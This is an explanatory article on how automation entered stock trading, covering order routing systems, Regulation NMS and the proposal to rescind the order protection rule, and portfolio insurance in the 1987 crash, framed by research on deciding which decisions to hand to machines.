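# Algorithmic and high-frequency trading: how speed and volume put machines in charge of high-stakes decisions

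## The decisions inside a stock trade and the stakes-first rule

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price, size or destination of an order to buy or sell. High-frequency trading (HFT) is a fast form of it in which a firm trades for its own account, reacts to events very quickly, sends many orders and holds what it buys only briefly. In the early 1970s, people still made every decision in a trade on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), and much of the work was telephoning, shouting and writing on paper.

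Machines took over stock trading piece by piece. By 1990, they could queue orders, match them and complete trades, as well as carry orders and prices, according to *Electronic Bulls and Bears* (1990), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Automated trading played a part in the crash of October 1987 and the Flash Crash of May 2010, and in 2012 a faulty order router nearly ruined the broker Knight Capital.

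Engineers have long asked which decisions to hand to a machine first in aircraft and power plants, and they now ask the same about AI agents. A common answer is to start where little can go wrong. Trading looks like a clear exception, since the sums are large and it was automated early, but whether it is one depends on what counts as a single decision.

### One sale, five decisions

A pension fund in 1971 might own 50,000 shares of a manufacturer and consider selling 20,000 of them. Such funds had become important customers. Private pension funds held about $58 billion of stock at the end of 1969, according to *Characteristics and Price Impacts of Block Trading in Common Stock* (1971), part of a large study by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator.

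In 1971, a fund's portfolio manager or an outside adviser decided whether to sell a stock at all. According to the SEC, typical triggers were a report by the fund's own analyst, a rise in withdrawals, or news about the company that reached every other fund too.

Then comes execution, which means deciding how to spread the sale over time. Shares on the floor traded in "round lots" of 100, so 20,000 shares made 200 lots. The fund's trader would call an "upstairs" broker, who worked in an office away from the floor. The broker could look for a buyer for the whole block, agree on a price by telephone, and then "cross" the trade on the floor with both sides already arranged. Or a colleague on the floor could sell the shares a few hundred at a time, slowing down when the price fell. An execution algorithm now does that second job by breaking a large order into pieces and trading them over time.

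Routing means choosing where to send each piece of an order. The NYSE floor was the obvious place, but regional exchanges traded the same stocks, and so did the "third market" of dealers who bought and sold listed shares off the exchange. In the two weeks of 1969 that the SEC sampled, the NYSE got only 57 percent of trades of 10,000 shares or more in its own listed stocks. A trader or broker chose by telephone, without seeing every market's quotes together. Brokers in exchange-listed stocks still had no combined display of those quotes in 1975, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. An order router makes this choice automatically, often splitting one parent order into several child orders and sending them to different places.

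An order needs someone to take the other side. A market maker does this by quoting a price to buy at and a higher price to sell at, and earns the difference for bearing the risk of holding the stock in between. On the NYSE floor, the market maker was the specialist, a dealer the exchange put in charge of a given stock. Specialists had a duty to buy or sell for themselves when nobody else would trade near the current price, and a duty to stay out of the way when customers were already willing to. But the 1971 study found that specialists were not handling block trades, and that those who took their duties seriously earned less than those who did not, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Institutional Investors and the Paperwork Crisis*.

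The last decision, called matching, is which buyer trades with which seller and at what price. Brokers made it face to face in front of the specialist's post. The specialist also looked after orders that customers had left to wait for a better price, and kept them in a looseleaf notebook until the computer screen arrived.

### What was in the notebook

That notebook was an order book, the list of orders waiting to trade, ranked by price and, when prices are equal, usually by time of arrival. The orders in it are limit orders, which trade only at a stated price or better. A market order trades at once at the best price available. Here is a small invented order book for the manufacturer's stock.

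| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell | $40.50 | 500 |
| Offers to sell | $40.25 | 200 |
| Bids to buy | $40.00 | 300 |
| Bids to buy | $39.75 | 400 |
| Bids to buy | $39.50 | 800 |
| Bids to buy | $39.00 | 1,500 |

The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best offer, here 25 cents. A market maker who buys 100 shares at $40.00 and sells them at $40.25 makes $25, provided the price does not fall in the meantime.

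A market order to sell 100 shares gets $40.00 and barely changes the order book. A market order to sell 1,000 takes all 300 shares at $40.00, all 400 at $39.75 and 300 more at $39.50, for an average of $39.75, and lowers the best bid by half a dollar. A market order for the pension fund's 20,000 shares would use up every bid on the list, down to $39.00, and leave 17,000 unsold. It would exhaust the stock's liquidity, which is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. The fund could instead leave a limit order to sell at $40.25, behind the 200 shares already there, and risk that no buyer ever comes. Most of the skill in execution lies in choosing between accepting a worse price and risking no sale.

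Time affects a trade through latency, the delay between a market event and the arrival of a trader's order in response. Suppose bad news comes out and two traders both want to sell 300 shares before the bids change. The first to arrive gets $40.00 a share and the second gets $39.75, so the slower trader loses $75. The loss is the same whether that trader is late by a minute or a thousandth of a second, because only the order of arrival counts. As late as 1990, the electronic link between American exchanges took a minute or two to fill an order.

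An index future is a contract whose value follows a stock index, so a fund that wants to get out of the market can sell the whole index in one trade instead of selling hundreds of stocks. Exchanges introduced these contracts in 1982. Other traders keep the prices of the future and the underlying stocks in line through index arbitrage, buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Heavy selling of futures therefore leads to selling of the stocks as well.

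### The rule

The stakes-first rule holds that people should first give machines the decisions that are low-stakes and easy to verify and reverse. It has no single inventor. Its academic background is research on cockpits and control rooms. In that field, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

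In its 2003 design standard, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, told designers to consider the stakes when deciding how much to automate. The standard's chapter *Automation* contains a ten-step scale that runs from a system that offers no help to one that acts without human intervention. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, designers should go no higher than the step where the machine suggests a preferred action. They may go higher when uncertainty and risk are both low.

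Writers on AI agents have since reached similar conclusions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it, including the three tests of criticality (how bad a failure would be), verifiability and reversibility. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), on agents that choose and buy things for people, lets the agent act alone where stakes are low, outcomes are checkable and the user can state a preference exactly. At the other extreme, a person keeps the final say. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests tracking which go/no-go decisions the companies building the most advanced models reserve for people, such as approving a large training run, and planting flawed proposals to see whether the people in charge reject them.

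These recommendations are about how much to delegate. A natural reading is that they also imply an order in time, with the safest decisions going first, but that is only an interpretation. None of these writers set out to describe how industries actually automate, so if trading automated in a different order, that would not refute their advice. It would show that an industry under pressure may not follow the advice, which is a separate concern.

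The FAA's standard also says that automation should not leave users without a means of overriding it "unless there is not enough time for the user to make a decision". Air traffic rarely moves that fast, but markets do, so in trading the exception can apply so often that the rule has little effect.

### Applying the tests to one order

How reversible a stock trade is depends on its size. Tomašev and colleagues give executing a financial trade, along with deleting a database, as an example of an irreversible task, which implies that trading should have been automated late. But a small trade can be reversed at a small loss. A fund that sells 100 shares at $40.00 by mistake can't simply cancel the sale, but it can buy 100 shares back at $40.25 and lose $25. It can't undo a large trade this way. If it sells 1,000 shares by mistake, the order book above has only 700 on offer.

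So do the other two tests, more or less, and the five decisions score very differently when taken one at a time.

| Decision | Cost of one mistake | When the mistake shows | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to sell 20,000 shares | A large part of the holding's gain or loss | Months or years later | Buying back, at a price the buying itself pushes up |
| When to sell the next few hundred (execution) | A slightly worse price | By the close, against the day's other trades | Adjusting the remaining pieces |
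| Where to send 100 shares (routing) | A few dollars | Within seconds, given a display of all quotes | Buying back across the spread |
| What price to quote (market making) | A loss on the shares that trade at it | Minutes or hours later | A new quote, and a trade to shed the stock |
| Whose order trades (matching) | One customer's place in the queue | At once, against the priority rules | Correcting the record |

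Someone applying the stakes-first rule to this table would automate matching and routing early and leave the decision to sell with a person. The rule works quite well here because the table measures stakes per decision, meaning what someone can lose if one automated decision, such as one small order, is wrong.

Aggregate stakes are what people can lose if the system that makes all such decisions fails, or if many systems fail together. The SEC's figures show how much larger they can be than the stakes of a single decision. In 1969 the average share on the NYSE traded at about $41, so a 100-share order was worth some $4,100, and a clerk who got its price wrong by one percent cost somebody $41. In the third quarter of 1970, trades of exactly 100 shares made up 37 percent of all transactions on the exchange. Together they moved 94 million shares, worth about $2.5 billion at that quarter's average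 price for large blocks. A machine that handled all of those orders could have repeated one small error thousands of times, against thousands of different counterparties, before anyone noticed, and buying everything back across the spread would then have been expensive or even impossible.

By contrast, large blocks (trades of 10,000 shares or more) made up less than 0.2 percent of transactions in that quarter but about 15 percent of the shares. The average block in 1969 was worth a little over $1 million, and people negotiated each one.

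Aggregate stakes can also build up when every program does exactly what its owner wants. Suppose ten funds each run a program that sells 300 shares when the price dips. One fund selling alone into the invented order book would get $40.00 a share. If all ten sell at once, they take every bid, average $39.33 a share and leave no buyers. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the 1987 crash, called it an "illusion of liquidity" when a market has enough buyers for a few sellers but far too few for everyone selling together.

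### The claim to test

The rival explanation for the order in which markets automated is workload. Trading volume on the NYSE roughly tripled between 1964 and 1968, and Wall Street's back offices could not keep up. Clerks worked seven-day weeks while stock certificates piled up, and in May 1968 the first brokerage firm failed under the strain. The SEC Historical Society blames a lack of automation for most of the disruption. Record-keeping is not one of the five decisions, so the episode is not direct evidence about them, but it shows that rising volume could overwhelm a business that relied on manual work.

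The claim is that markets first automated the decisions that came too often, or needed answers too fast, for people to keep making them, and that low stakes were at most a side effect. This is hard to test against the stakes-first rule because the two explanations usually predict the same thing. Splitting a given amount of trading into more orders makes each order smaller, so the most frequent decisions also tend to have the lowest stakes. Only cases where frequent decisions have high stakes, or infrequent ones have low stakes, can separate the two explanations. It would be evidence for speed and volume if machines took over large decisions early because people were too slow to carry them out, whereas it would be evidence for the stakes-first rule if they took over small, checkable, easily reversed decisions that people had plenty of time to make.

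## Order routing, from 100-share wires to automatic routers

Exchanges automated routing first. Their early machines only carried orders, and people still chose where to send them. In *Automation in U.S. and Foreign Securities Markets*, the SEC (1989) attributed the change to rising volume, better computers and communications, and lower costs. All three causes fit the workload explanation, but the list omits the brokers and specialists who owned the NYSE and had a large say in which jobs were automated.

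### Carrying the order

Keith and Grody describe in *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange* how an order crossed the NYSE floor by hand. It reached a booth at the edge of the floor by telephone or printer. Whether the order was for 100 shares or 10,000, a floor broker walked it to the post where the stock traded and made the trade with another broker or the specialist. An exchange employee who overheard the price marked it on a card and fed the card into a reader. The broker then went back to the booth and made sure a report reached the office that had sent the order.

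An average volume of 13 million shares a day led to the back-office crisis of 1968, according to *The U.S. National Market System*, a speech by NYSE chairman Batten (1980). Some firms made the crisis worse by hiring many inexperienced people, or by rushing to computerize work they had not properly analyzed. By 1980, average volume was more than 44 million shares a day.

According to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, the Pacific Coast Stock Exchange had computerized its back offices by 1968, and Bill Lupien, an exchange official, worried that the trading floor would be the next part to fall behind. In response, the exchange introduced SCOREX in 1969, beginning with odd lots (orders for fewer than 100 shares). SCOREX was the first system on an American stock exchange to execute orders as well as route them.

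The NYSE also started with odd lots, in 1966. Keith and Grody say this was because experiments with odd lots did not threaten the main business of anyone important. Bigger plans failed, including CENTAUR, which would have had brokers walking around the floor with terminals powered by batteries strapped to their belts. Some brokers resisted even small changes. When the head broker of one large firm found that somebody had cross-hatched fields on his order forms to help the keypunch operators, he stood in the middle of the floor tearing up tickets and refused to trade until the old forms came back.

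Brokers did accept the Designated Order Turnaround system (DOT), which the NYSE introduced in March 1976. Its designers planned it in about an afternoon. A brokerage firm sent an order from its office to the exchange's message switch, the computer that passed orders to the floor. The order came out at the specialist's post on a card that looked much like an ordinary order ticket. The specialist made the trade and marked a number on the card, which a computer used to look up the rest of the order's details for the report. DOT was useful even if only a few specialists took part, whereas CENTAUR had needed nearly everyone to join before it could help anyone.

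At first, DOT accepted orders of only 100 shares. By 1989 it took market orders of up to 30,099 shares and limit orders of up to 99,999.

The end of fixed commissions probably helped DOT spread. American brokers had charged customers on a fixed scale for nearly two centuries, and the last fixed rates ended on May 1, 1975. Batten said the change generally made trading cheaper for investors, which left brokers with less income from each order to pay someone to carry it across the floor. DOT bypassed the firm's trading desk and the floor broker, and by 1989 firms paid no floor brokerage on DOT orders of up to 2,099 shares. But the end of fixed commissions is unlikely to have been the only cause, because the SEC Historical Society dates the start of work on DOT to 1973.

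The NYSE renamed the system SuperDOT in 1984. From 1985 a firm could store lists of up to 500 market orders on a personal computer and send a whole list to the floor at once, so one person could sell stocks from across the market in a few moments. For 1986 the exchange planned for an average of 125 million shares a day but aimed to handle up to 500 million, because it could not turn customers away at busy times as a telephone company can. Orders in October 1987 still far exceeded the peak it had forecast.

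### Fifteen seconds to step in

The regional exchanges went further than the NYSE by letting machines complete small trades, but they gave the specialist a chance to intervene first. On the Midwest Stock Exchange's MAX system, which started in 1981, a customer's market order for up to 1,099 shares appeared on a screen at the specialist's post for 15 seconds. Suppose a customer wanted to sell 100 shares of the manufacturer's stock when the best bid on any linked exchange was $40.00 and the best offer was $40.25. The specialist could pay, say, $40.125, giving the customer an extra $12.50. If the specialist did nothing, the machine executed the order at $40.00 and the specialist had to buy the shares.

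SCOREX worked the same way by 1989, and the Boston Stock Exchange's BEACON system gave its specialists the same 15 seconds from 1987. A specialist could therefore improve a price but not hold up the trade. MAX handled about 70 percent of the Midwest exchange's trades but only 30 percent of its share volume.

For a while, even the NYSE executed some orders by default. From August 1983, if a small DOT order waited on the floor for three minutes, the system executed it at the price of the last sale before the order arrived. From 1985 it used the current quote instead. The feature soon mattered less, because specialists were replacing their notebooks with electronic order books, from which they usually filled orders in under three minutes.

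Nasdaq, the electronic quotation system of the National Association of Securities Dealers, had no trading floor. Dealers displayed prices on screens and traded by telephone. In January 1985 the association added the Small Order Execution System (SOES), which executed small customer orders at the best displayed quote and assigned them to market makers in rotation. Orders were limited to 1,000 shares for most large Nasdaq stocks and 500 or 250 for the rest.

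SOES was voluntary at first, but it became compulsory in 1988 after many market makers withdrew from it during the crash of October 1987. Market makers could ignore a ringing telephone, as many had during the crash, but SOES executed orders automatically at whatever price was on the screen. According to the SEC Historical Society, day traders then found that they could profit from market makers who were slow to update their prices, and became known as "SOES bandits".

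| System | Market | Started | Largest order by 1989 | How a trade was completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOREX | Pacific | 1969 | 1,099 shares | By machine, unless the specialist gave a better price within 15 seconds |
| DOT, later SuperDOT | NYSE | 1976 | 30,099 shares (market orders), 99,999 (limit orders) | By the specialist, with a three-minute default for small orders in some stocks |
| MAX | Midwest | 1981 | 1,099 shares | As on SCOREX |
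| SOES | Nasdaq | 1985 | 250, 500 or 1,000 shares, depending on the stock | By machine, against market makers in rotation |

The highest limits belonged to the system that normally left the trade itself to a person, which fits the stakes-first rule.

### Prices between the quotes

Twenty years after SCOREX, people still executed most trades. The SEC estimated that manual trades made up about 93 percent of share volume and 78 percent of transactions in NYSE-listed stocks. Orders that arrived through SuperDOT counted as manual because a specialist still had to trade them. Automated trades made up the other 22 percent of transactions but only 7 percent of share volume, so they were on average about a quarter the size of manual trades.

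Tokyo and Toronto had also automated routing more widely than execution. Tokyo's exchange had kept 150 stocks, which made up about 75 percent of share volume, out of its automatic trading system. Those stocks were so busy that, according to one account the SEC cited, a running ticker of their trades would have been useless. Tokyo therefore did not decide what to automate by volume alone, or it would have started with these stocks.

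One argument for keeping people was that they could find a better price. An automatic system traded at the displayed bid or offer, and the SEC warned that its customers lost the chance of a price in between. On the NYSE, as many as 35 percent of trades took place between the bid and offer under some conditions, though the chances of such trades were limited on the regional exchanges. In return, customers of automatic systems got a faster trade and more assurance that they would receive the displayed price. According to the SEC Historical Society, however, the manual markets gave a price better than the quote half the time and worse the other half. These figures alone don't show whether customers lost money by using the machines, since that also depends on how much better or worse the prices were.

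Batten made the best-known defense of keeping people in charge. In his 1980 speech, he said that the NYSE and its partners had designed the Intermarket Trading System (ITS) to respect "the crucial importance of human judgment in making execution decisions". From 1978, ITS let a broker on one exchange send an order to another that showed a better price. The SEC Historical Society quotes Batten as if he meant NYSE technology in general. That reading is nearly right, because he also stressed that DOT did not execute orders automatically.

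On ITS, a person had to notice the better price, decide to pursue it and wait for someone on the other floor to respond. Batten (1979) reported in *Competition and Technology* that an order and its reply took 45 seconds on average. Lupien, who had suggested linking the exchanges, later said there was "no question" that they could have automated the trades too, but that the NYSE did not want to. Its members supported technology as long as it did not affect their own positions.

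Critics complained that brokers tended to ignore ITS when markets were busy. Batten replied that every exchange usually showed the same price in busy markets, so brokers had no reason to look elsewhere. That may explain part of the pattern, but the SEC Historical Society reports that NYSE specialists ignored ITS even when they may have been obliged to use it. Batten himself estimated that the better prices available through ITS saved customers about $20 million in the first nine months of 1980.

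### Rules for electronic prices

Choosing between markets by hand became much harder after the SEC's order handling rules took effect in 1997. Market makers who held a customer's limit order at a better price than their own quote generally had to display the order or pass it on. Better prices that market makers posted on private electronic markets, called electronic communications networks, also had to become available to the public. The best price for a stock could now appear in any of several places, and a program could watch them all.

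The NYSE was slow to automate. In 1999 its directors approved a plan to execute orders of 1,000 shares or fewer automatically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE to Set Up an Electronic Trading System*. Defenders of the floor still argued that a broker might sense when waiting a little would bring a better price. A later NYSE chief, John Thain, favored a division of labor close to the stakes-first rule. He wanted machines to handle routine trades while specialists and brokers managed "imbalances in supply and demand", as Investment Executive's *NYSE's automatic transition* reported.

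Regulation NMS, a package of market rules that the SEC adopted in 2005, made a manual floor much harder to sustain. Its central provision, Rule 611, usually called the order protection rule, requires exchanges and other trading venues to have procedures to prevent trade-throughs. A trade-through is a trade at a worse price than a protected quotation on another market, such as a sale at $39.98 while another exchange is displaying a protected bid of $40.00. According to the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), a protected quotation must be the best bid or offer on its exchange, for at least one round lot, and other traders must be able to access its full displayed size immediately and automatically. The rule does not protect an exchange's second-best price or give priority to the order that arrived first.

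Earlier rules had protected manual quotations as well as automated ones. Rule 611 let other markets trade past a price that only a person on a floor could accept. In October 2006 the NYSE began offering fully automatic access to its displayed prices, and the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) cites Rule 611 as an important reason for the change. It gives these figures for trading in NYSE-listed stocks.

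| Measure | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's average time to execute a small order that could trade at once | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| NYSE's share of volume | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million (January to October) |
| Shares per day, all markets | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion (January to October) |
| Average trade | 724 shares | 268 shares (January to October) |

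Technology and competition were changing at the same time, so these numbers can't show how much of the difference was due to Regulation NMS. They do complicate the workload explanation. The number of shares traded nearly tripled, but the number of trades rose more than sevenfold, because the average trade shrank by almost two-thirds. Much of the extra work therefore came from splitting the same amount of trading into smaller trades, which automation had made cheap to execute. The volume that overwhelmed people in 1968 predated the machines, but by 2009 much of the volume depended on them.

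### How a router splits an order

Suppose a broker's router receives a parent order to sell 1,000 shares of the manufacturer's stock at $39.98 or better. Prices now move in cents, and three exchanges show these bids.

| Exchange | Best bid | Shares wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A | $40.00 | 300 |
| B | $39.99 | 400 |
| C | $39.98 | 1,000 |

The router ranks the bids by price and works down the list. It assigns 300 shares to A and 400 to B, which leaves 300 for C, and sends the three child orders at the same moment. If it sent them one after another, traders who saw the sale on A might withdraw their bids on B before the next order arrived.

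Sending them all at once raises a legal problem. When C's order arrives, A and B may still be displaying better bids, so a trade on C at $39.98 would look like a trade-through. The router therefore marks each child order as an intermarket sweep order. The mark means that the sender has also sent orders for the full displayed size of every better protected bid, so C can trade without checking the other exchanges.

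If everything goes to plan, the order brings in $39,990, an average of $39.99 a share. Selling all 1,000 shares on C would have brought in $39,980. The router must also consider fees, because many exchanges charge whoever trades against a displayed order. Regulation NMS originally capped that charge at 0.3 cents a share. If A and B charged the full amount and C charged nothing, splitting the order would cost $2.10 in fees and still leave the customer $7.90 better off than selling everything on C.

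Suppose the bid on B disappears just before the child order gets there. B returns the 400 shares unsold, and the router checks the market again and sends them to C, which still has a bid for 700. The customer ends up with $39,986, or $4 less than planned. The router must also keep an accurate count of the shares it has sold so that it stops at 1,000. In 2012, Knight Capital's router kept sending orders when it should have stopped.

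A person with three screens could do this arithmetic in a minute or so, but the bids would probably have changed by then. There were also far too many orders to handle this way. The 22.1 million daily trades of 2009 average more than 900 a second over a trading day of six and a half hours. And there were many more than three venues to compare. In September 2009, orders could go to registered exchanges, five active electronic communications networks, about 32 "dark pools" that did not display their prices, and more than 200 brokers who took the other side of customers' orders themselves.

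### The proposal to drop the order protection rule

The SEC held a roundtable on Rule 611 in September 2025 and proposed to rescind the rule on June 11, 2026. Comments were due by August 17, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026). SEC Chairman Paul Atkins voted against Regulation NMS as a commissioner in 2005, and Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule* quotes him calling the order protection rule "a grave misstep".

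The SEC argues, in part, that routers have made the rule unnecessary. In 2005 many of the links between markets were slow, but brokers can now reach every market quickly. Brokers also have a separate duty of best execution, which requires them to seek the most favorable terms reasonably available for a customer.

The SEC also blames the rule for costs and for the growing number of exchanges. A broker can't ignore an exchange with protected quotes, however little trading happens there. Gayed (2026) reports in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, an investment newsletter article, that American stocks now trade on seventeen exchanges, ten of which each have less than 1 percent of the dollar volume. The SEC estimates that a broker connected to every exchange pays about $5.7 million a year for data and connections.

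Opponents of the change, including five US senators and the large trading firm Citadel Securities, expect investors to pay for it. The SEC does not expect average prices for small investors' orders to change significantly, but it accepts that some orders could get worse prices.

The disagreement is partly about whether a broker's general duty to obtain the best terms reasonably available can replace a specific price test. A computer can apply the price test by comparing a trade with the protected quotes at that moment and flagging a worse price. The general duty is harder to check because the best terms can depend on speed, fees and the chance of completing the whole order as well as price. But the price test can force a router to go first to a small quote at a slightly better price when starting elsewhere would serve a large order better.

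The SEC received about 1,200 comments. In October 2026 Jamie Selway, who runs its trading division, said the decision was "a Q1 event in all likelihood", meaning the first quarter of 2027.

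## Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

By 1987 a fund could quickly sell stocks across the whole market through SuperDOT (DOT for short), or sell index futures in Chicago. Portfolio insurance is a rule for selling stocks or index futures as prices fall, to limit a fund's losses to a chosen level. The rule turns the decision to sell into a calculation, although a stakes-first approach would leave that decision to a person.

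On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. Its largest one-day fall in the crash of 1929 was 12.8 percent. Portfolio insurers were among the biggest sellers that Monday in 1987, and economists have argued ever since about how much of the fall they caused.

### How the rule works

The simplest version is constant-proportion portfolio insurance, which sets the amount a fund holds in stocks by one formula:

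stock exposure = m × (wealth − floor)

The cushion is the most the fund is prepared to lose, which is the gap between its wealth and its floor. The fund holds a fixed multiple, m, of the cushion in stocks. For example, a fund with wealth of 100, a floor of 90 and m = 5 has a cushion of 10, so it holds 50 in stocks and 50 in cash. If stocks fall 4 percent, its stocks are worth 48 and the whole fund is worth 98. The cushion is now 8 and the target for stocks is 40, so the fund has to sell 8. If stocks fall another 4 percent, it has to sell 6.4 more.

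Each sale is m − 1 times the fund's latest loss, so here a loss of 2 leads to a sale of 4 × 2 = 8. The same rule makes the fund buy after prices rise. With m = 1, it would never trade. According to *Dynamic Strategies for Asset Allocation*, an article comparing such rules, any strategy of selling as stocks fall and buying as they rise amounts to buying portfolio insurance.

The fund is sure to stay above its floor only if it can sell stocks as prices fall. With m = 5, stocks can fall 20 percent between one trade and the next before the fund falls below its floor. If a fund started October 19 with 50 in stocks that matched the Dow and could not trade all day, it would have lost 11.3 and ended at 88.7.

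Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, the leading seller of portfolio insurance, offered a more elaborate version that imitated a put option. A put is the right to sell something at a fixed price on or before a set date, so owning a put on its stocks limits how much a fund can lose. Large funds could not easily buy real puts. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* (Jacobs, 1997) explains that exchange-listed puts had standard terms and mostly short lives, and that the SEC limited how many one investor could hold. Trading in index puts was also thin, according to McGraw Hill's textbook note *Two mysterious crashes*. But in 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published a method for reproducing an option by repeatedly shifting money between a stock and cash. Hayne Leland, one of the firm's founders, applied this method to whole portfolios.

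The constant-proportion rule uses only the fund's wealth, its floor and the multiple. The option-based version also uses interest rates, the expected volatility of the market and the time left on the insurance. Suppose the index is at 100, the floor is 90, interest is 6 percent, volatility is 20 percent a year and there are no dividends. With a year to go, the Black–Scholes formula sets the stock holding at 82 percent of a full position, and a 10 percent fall in the index cuts it to 66 percent. With a month to go, the same fall cuts the holding from 97 percent to 55 percent. Two funds with the same floor could therefore have very different amounts to sell on the same day.

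Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, wrote that every portfolio insurance program depended on low trading costs and continuous prices, and that the crash had undermined both. Rubinstein, a founder of the firm that sold the product, found that most programs still stayed above their minimum returns, or floors, though many did worse than expected. Jacobs, a money manager and a critic of the product, wrote that chaotic trading left many insurers substantially below their floors. Both accounts can be right, because the many that fell below their floors could still have been a minority.

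### How selling moved from Chicago to New York

Most portfolio insurers sold futures, which were quicker and cheaper to trade than stocks. Several had to, because their clients allowed them to trade only futures.

An index future normally costs slightly more than the index. Its buyer can keep cash earning interest until the contract ends, and that interest usually exceeds the dividends the buyer misses by not owning the stocks. The usual formula is F = S × e^((r − d)T), where F is the price of the future, S the index, r the interest rate, d the dividend yield and T the time left in years. If the index is at 300, interest is 7 percent, dividends are 3 percent and the contract has three months left, the future should cost about 303.

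If insurers sell so many futures that the price drops to 297, an index arbitrageur who owns the stocks can sell them at 300, buy the future at 297 and keep the cash until the contract ends. Compared with holding the stocks, this gains 3 points from the lower price and another 3 from interest on the cash, net of the missed dividends. One contract on the Standard & Poor's 500 index (S&P 500), which traded at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), was worth $500 times the index, so the 6 points come to about $3,000, before costs, on $150,000 of stock.

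The arbitrageur's purchase supports the futures price, but the matching sale of stocks pushes stock prices down. That shrinks the cushions of insured funds, which then sell more futures, and the cycle repeats. The economist Peter Fortune called this account the cascade theory in a 1993 article in the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's journal.

Much of the loop was still manual.

| Step | What machines did | What people did |
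|---|---|---|
| Deciding how much to sell | Calculated the target holding | Chose the floor, and decided whether to follow the calculation |
| Selling futures | Displayed prices | Traded face to face in the CME's pit |
| Index arbitrage | Often drew up and sent the list of stock orders | Decided whether the price gap was worth trading |
| Getting stock orders to the NYSE floor | DOT carried them and printed them at the specialists' posts | Sent the orders from the firm's office |
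| Trading NYSE stocks | Very little, apart from a default for some small orders | Specialists and floor brokers made the trades |
| Trading small Nasdaq orders | SOES and brokers' own systems executed them | Market makers set the quotes and could withdraw |

Newspapers blamed the crash on "program trading", a phrase that suggests computers selling on their own. As Fortune points out, the NYSE used it for any order worth at least $1 million and covering at least 15 stocks, whether a person or a computer had started it.

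### From Wednesday to Tuesday

The fullest record of the crash is the report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, usually called the Brady report after its chairman, Nicholas Brady. The task force's staff assembled databases of individual trades in stocks, futures and options.

| Day in October 1987 | Change in the Dow (points) | Insurers' sales of futures | Index arbitrageurs' sales of stock |
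|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | −95 | $0.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Thursday 15 | −57 | $1.0 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Friday 16 | −108 | $2.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Monday 19 | −508 | $4.0 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Tuesday 20 | +102 | $2.8 billion | $0.1 billion |

The decline began on Wednesday morning, when the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected, and the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds rose above 10 percent. The same day, members of a congressional committee announced a bill to remove tax benefits from corporate takeovers, which lowered the share prices of companies that investors had expected to be acquired. The loop was already visible shortly after noon, when insurers sold futures, arbitrageurs sold $300 million of stock within an hour, and the Dow lost 45 points.

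By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10 percent, and a typical insurance model then required a fund to sell more than 20 percent of its portfolio. Insurance programs covered $60 billion to $90 billion of stock, so the models required sales of at least $12 billion, but insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly all week, and over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70 percent of its remaining stocks on Monday.

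Other traders understood how the formulas worked and knew that the insurers were behind on their selling, so they could sell first and hope to buy back at lower prices. A few mutual fund groups also had to raise cash, because customers could easily withdraw their money and many were doing so.

On Monday, firms loaded almost $500 million of sell orders into DOT before the market opened. Half came from arbitrageurs responding to an apparent record discount of futures to stocks. Much of that discount was false because the published indexes still used Friday's closing prices for 187 stocks that had not opened on time. Specialists had too many sell orders to open them. When these stocks opened at much lower prices, the arbitrageurs found they had sold for less than they expected. At about 10:50 they rushed to buy futures to complete their trades, which set off a stock market rally that lasted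 about an hour.

Meanwhile, one institution that had been selling futures began selling stocks directly. It sent 13 batches through DOT, each worth just under $100 million, and stopped at about 2 p.m. Between 11:40 and 2:00 the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950, partly because of reports that the NYSE might close.

Then the link between the two markets failed. DOT was so far behind that arbitrageurs could not tell what price they would get for their stocks, so many stopped trading. This left fewer buyers for futures, which portfolio insurers kept selling. The discount on futures grew to 20 index points, and this time it was real. Potential buyers of stocks took it as a forecast of further falls and stayed away. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes.

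The selling was highly concentrated. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock on Monday, out of almost $21 billion traded on the NYSE, and three sold $2.8 billion of futures. Even so, insurers as a group sold only a small fraction of what their formulas required.

Prices jumped at the open on Tuesday, after the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with money. By then the NYSE had barred brokers from using DOT for index arbitrage for their own accounts, so the stock and futures markets remained disconnected. Futures fell 27 percent between 10:00 and 12:15, to a price that implied a Dow of about 1,400 when the actual index was just above 1,700.

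The financial system was also close to breaking down. Traders who lose money on futures must pay their losses through a clearinghouse, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades. The CME's clearinghouse was hours late paying $1.5 billion to two firms, and false rumors spread that it had failed. Banks became reluctant to lend to brokers, some of whom needed credit to keep trading.

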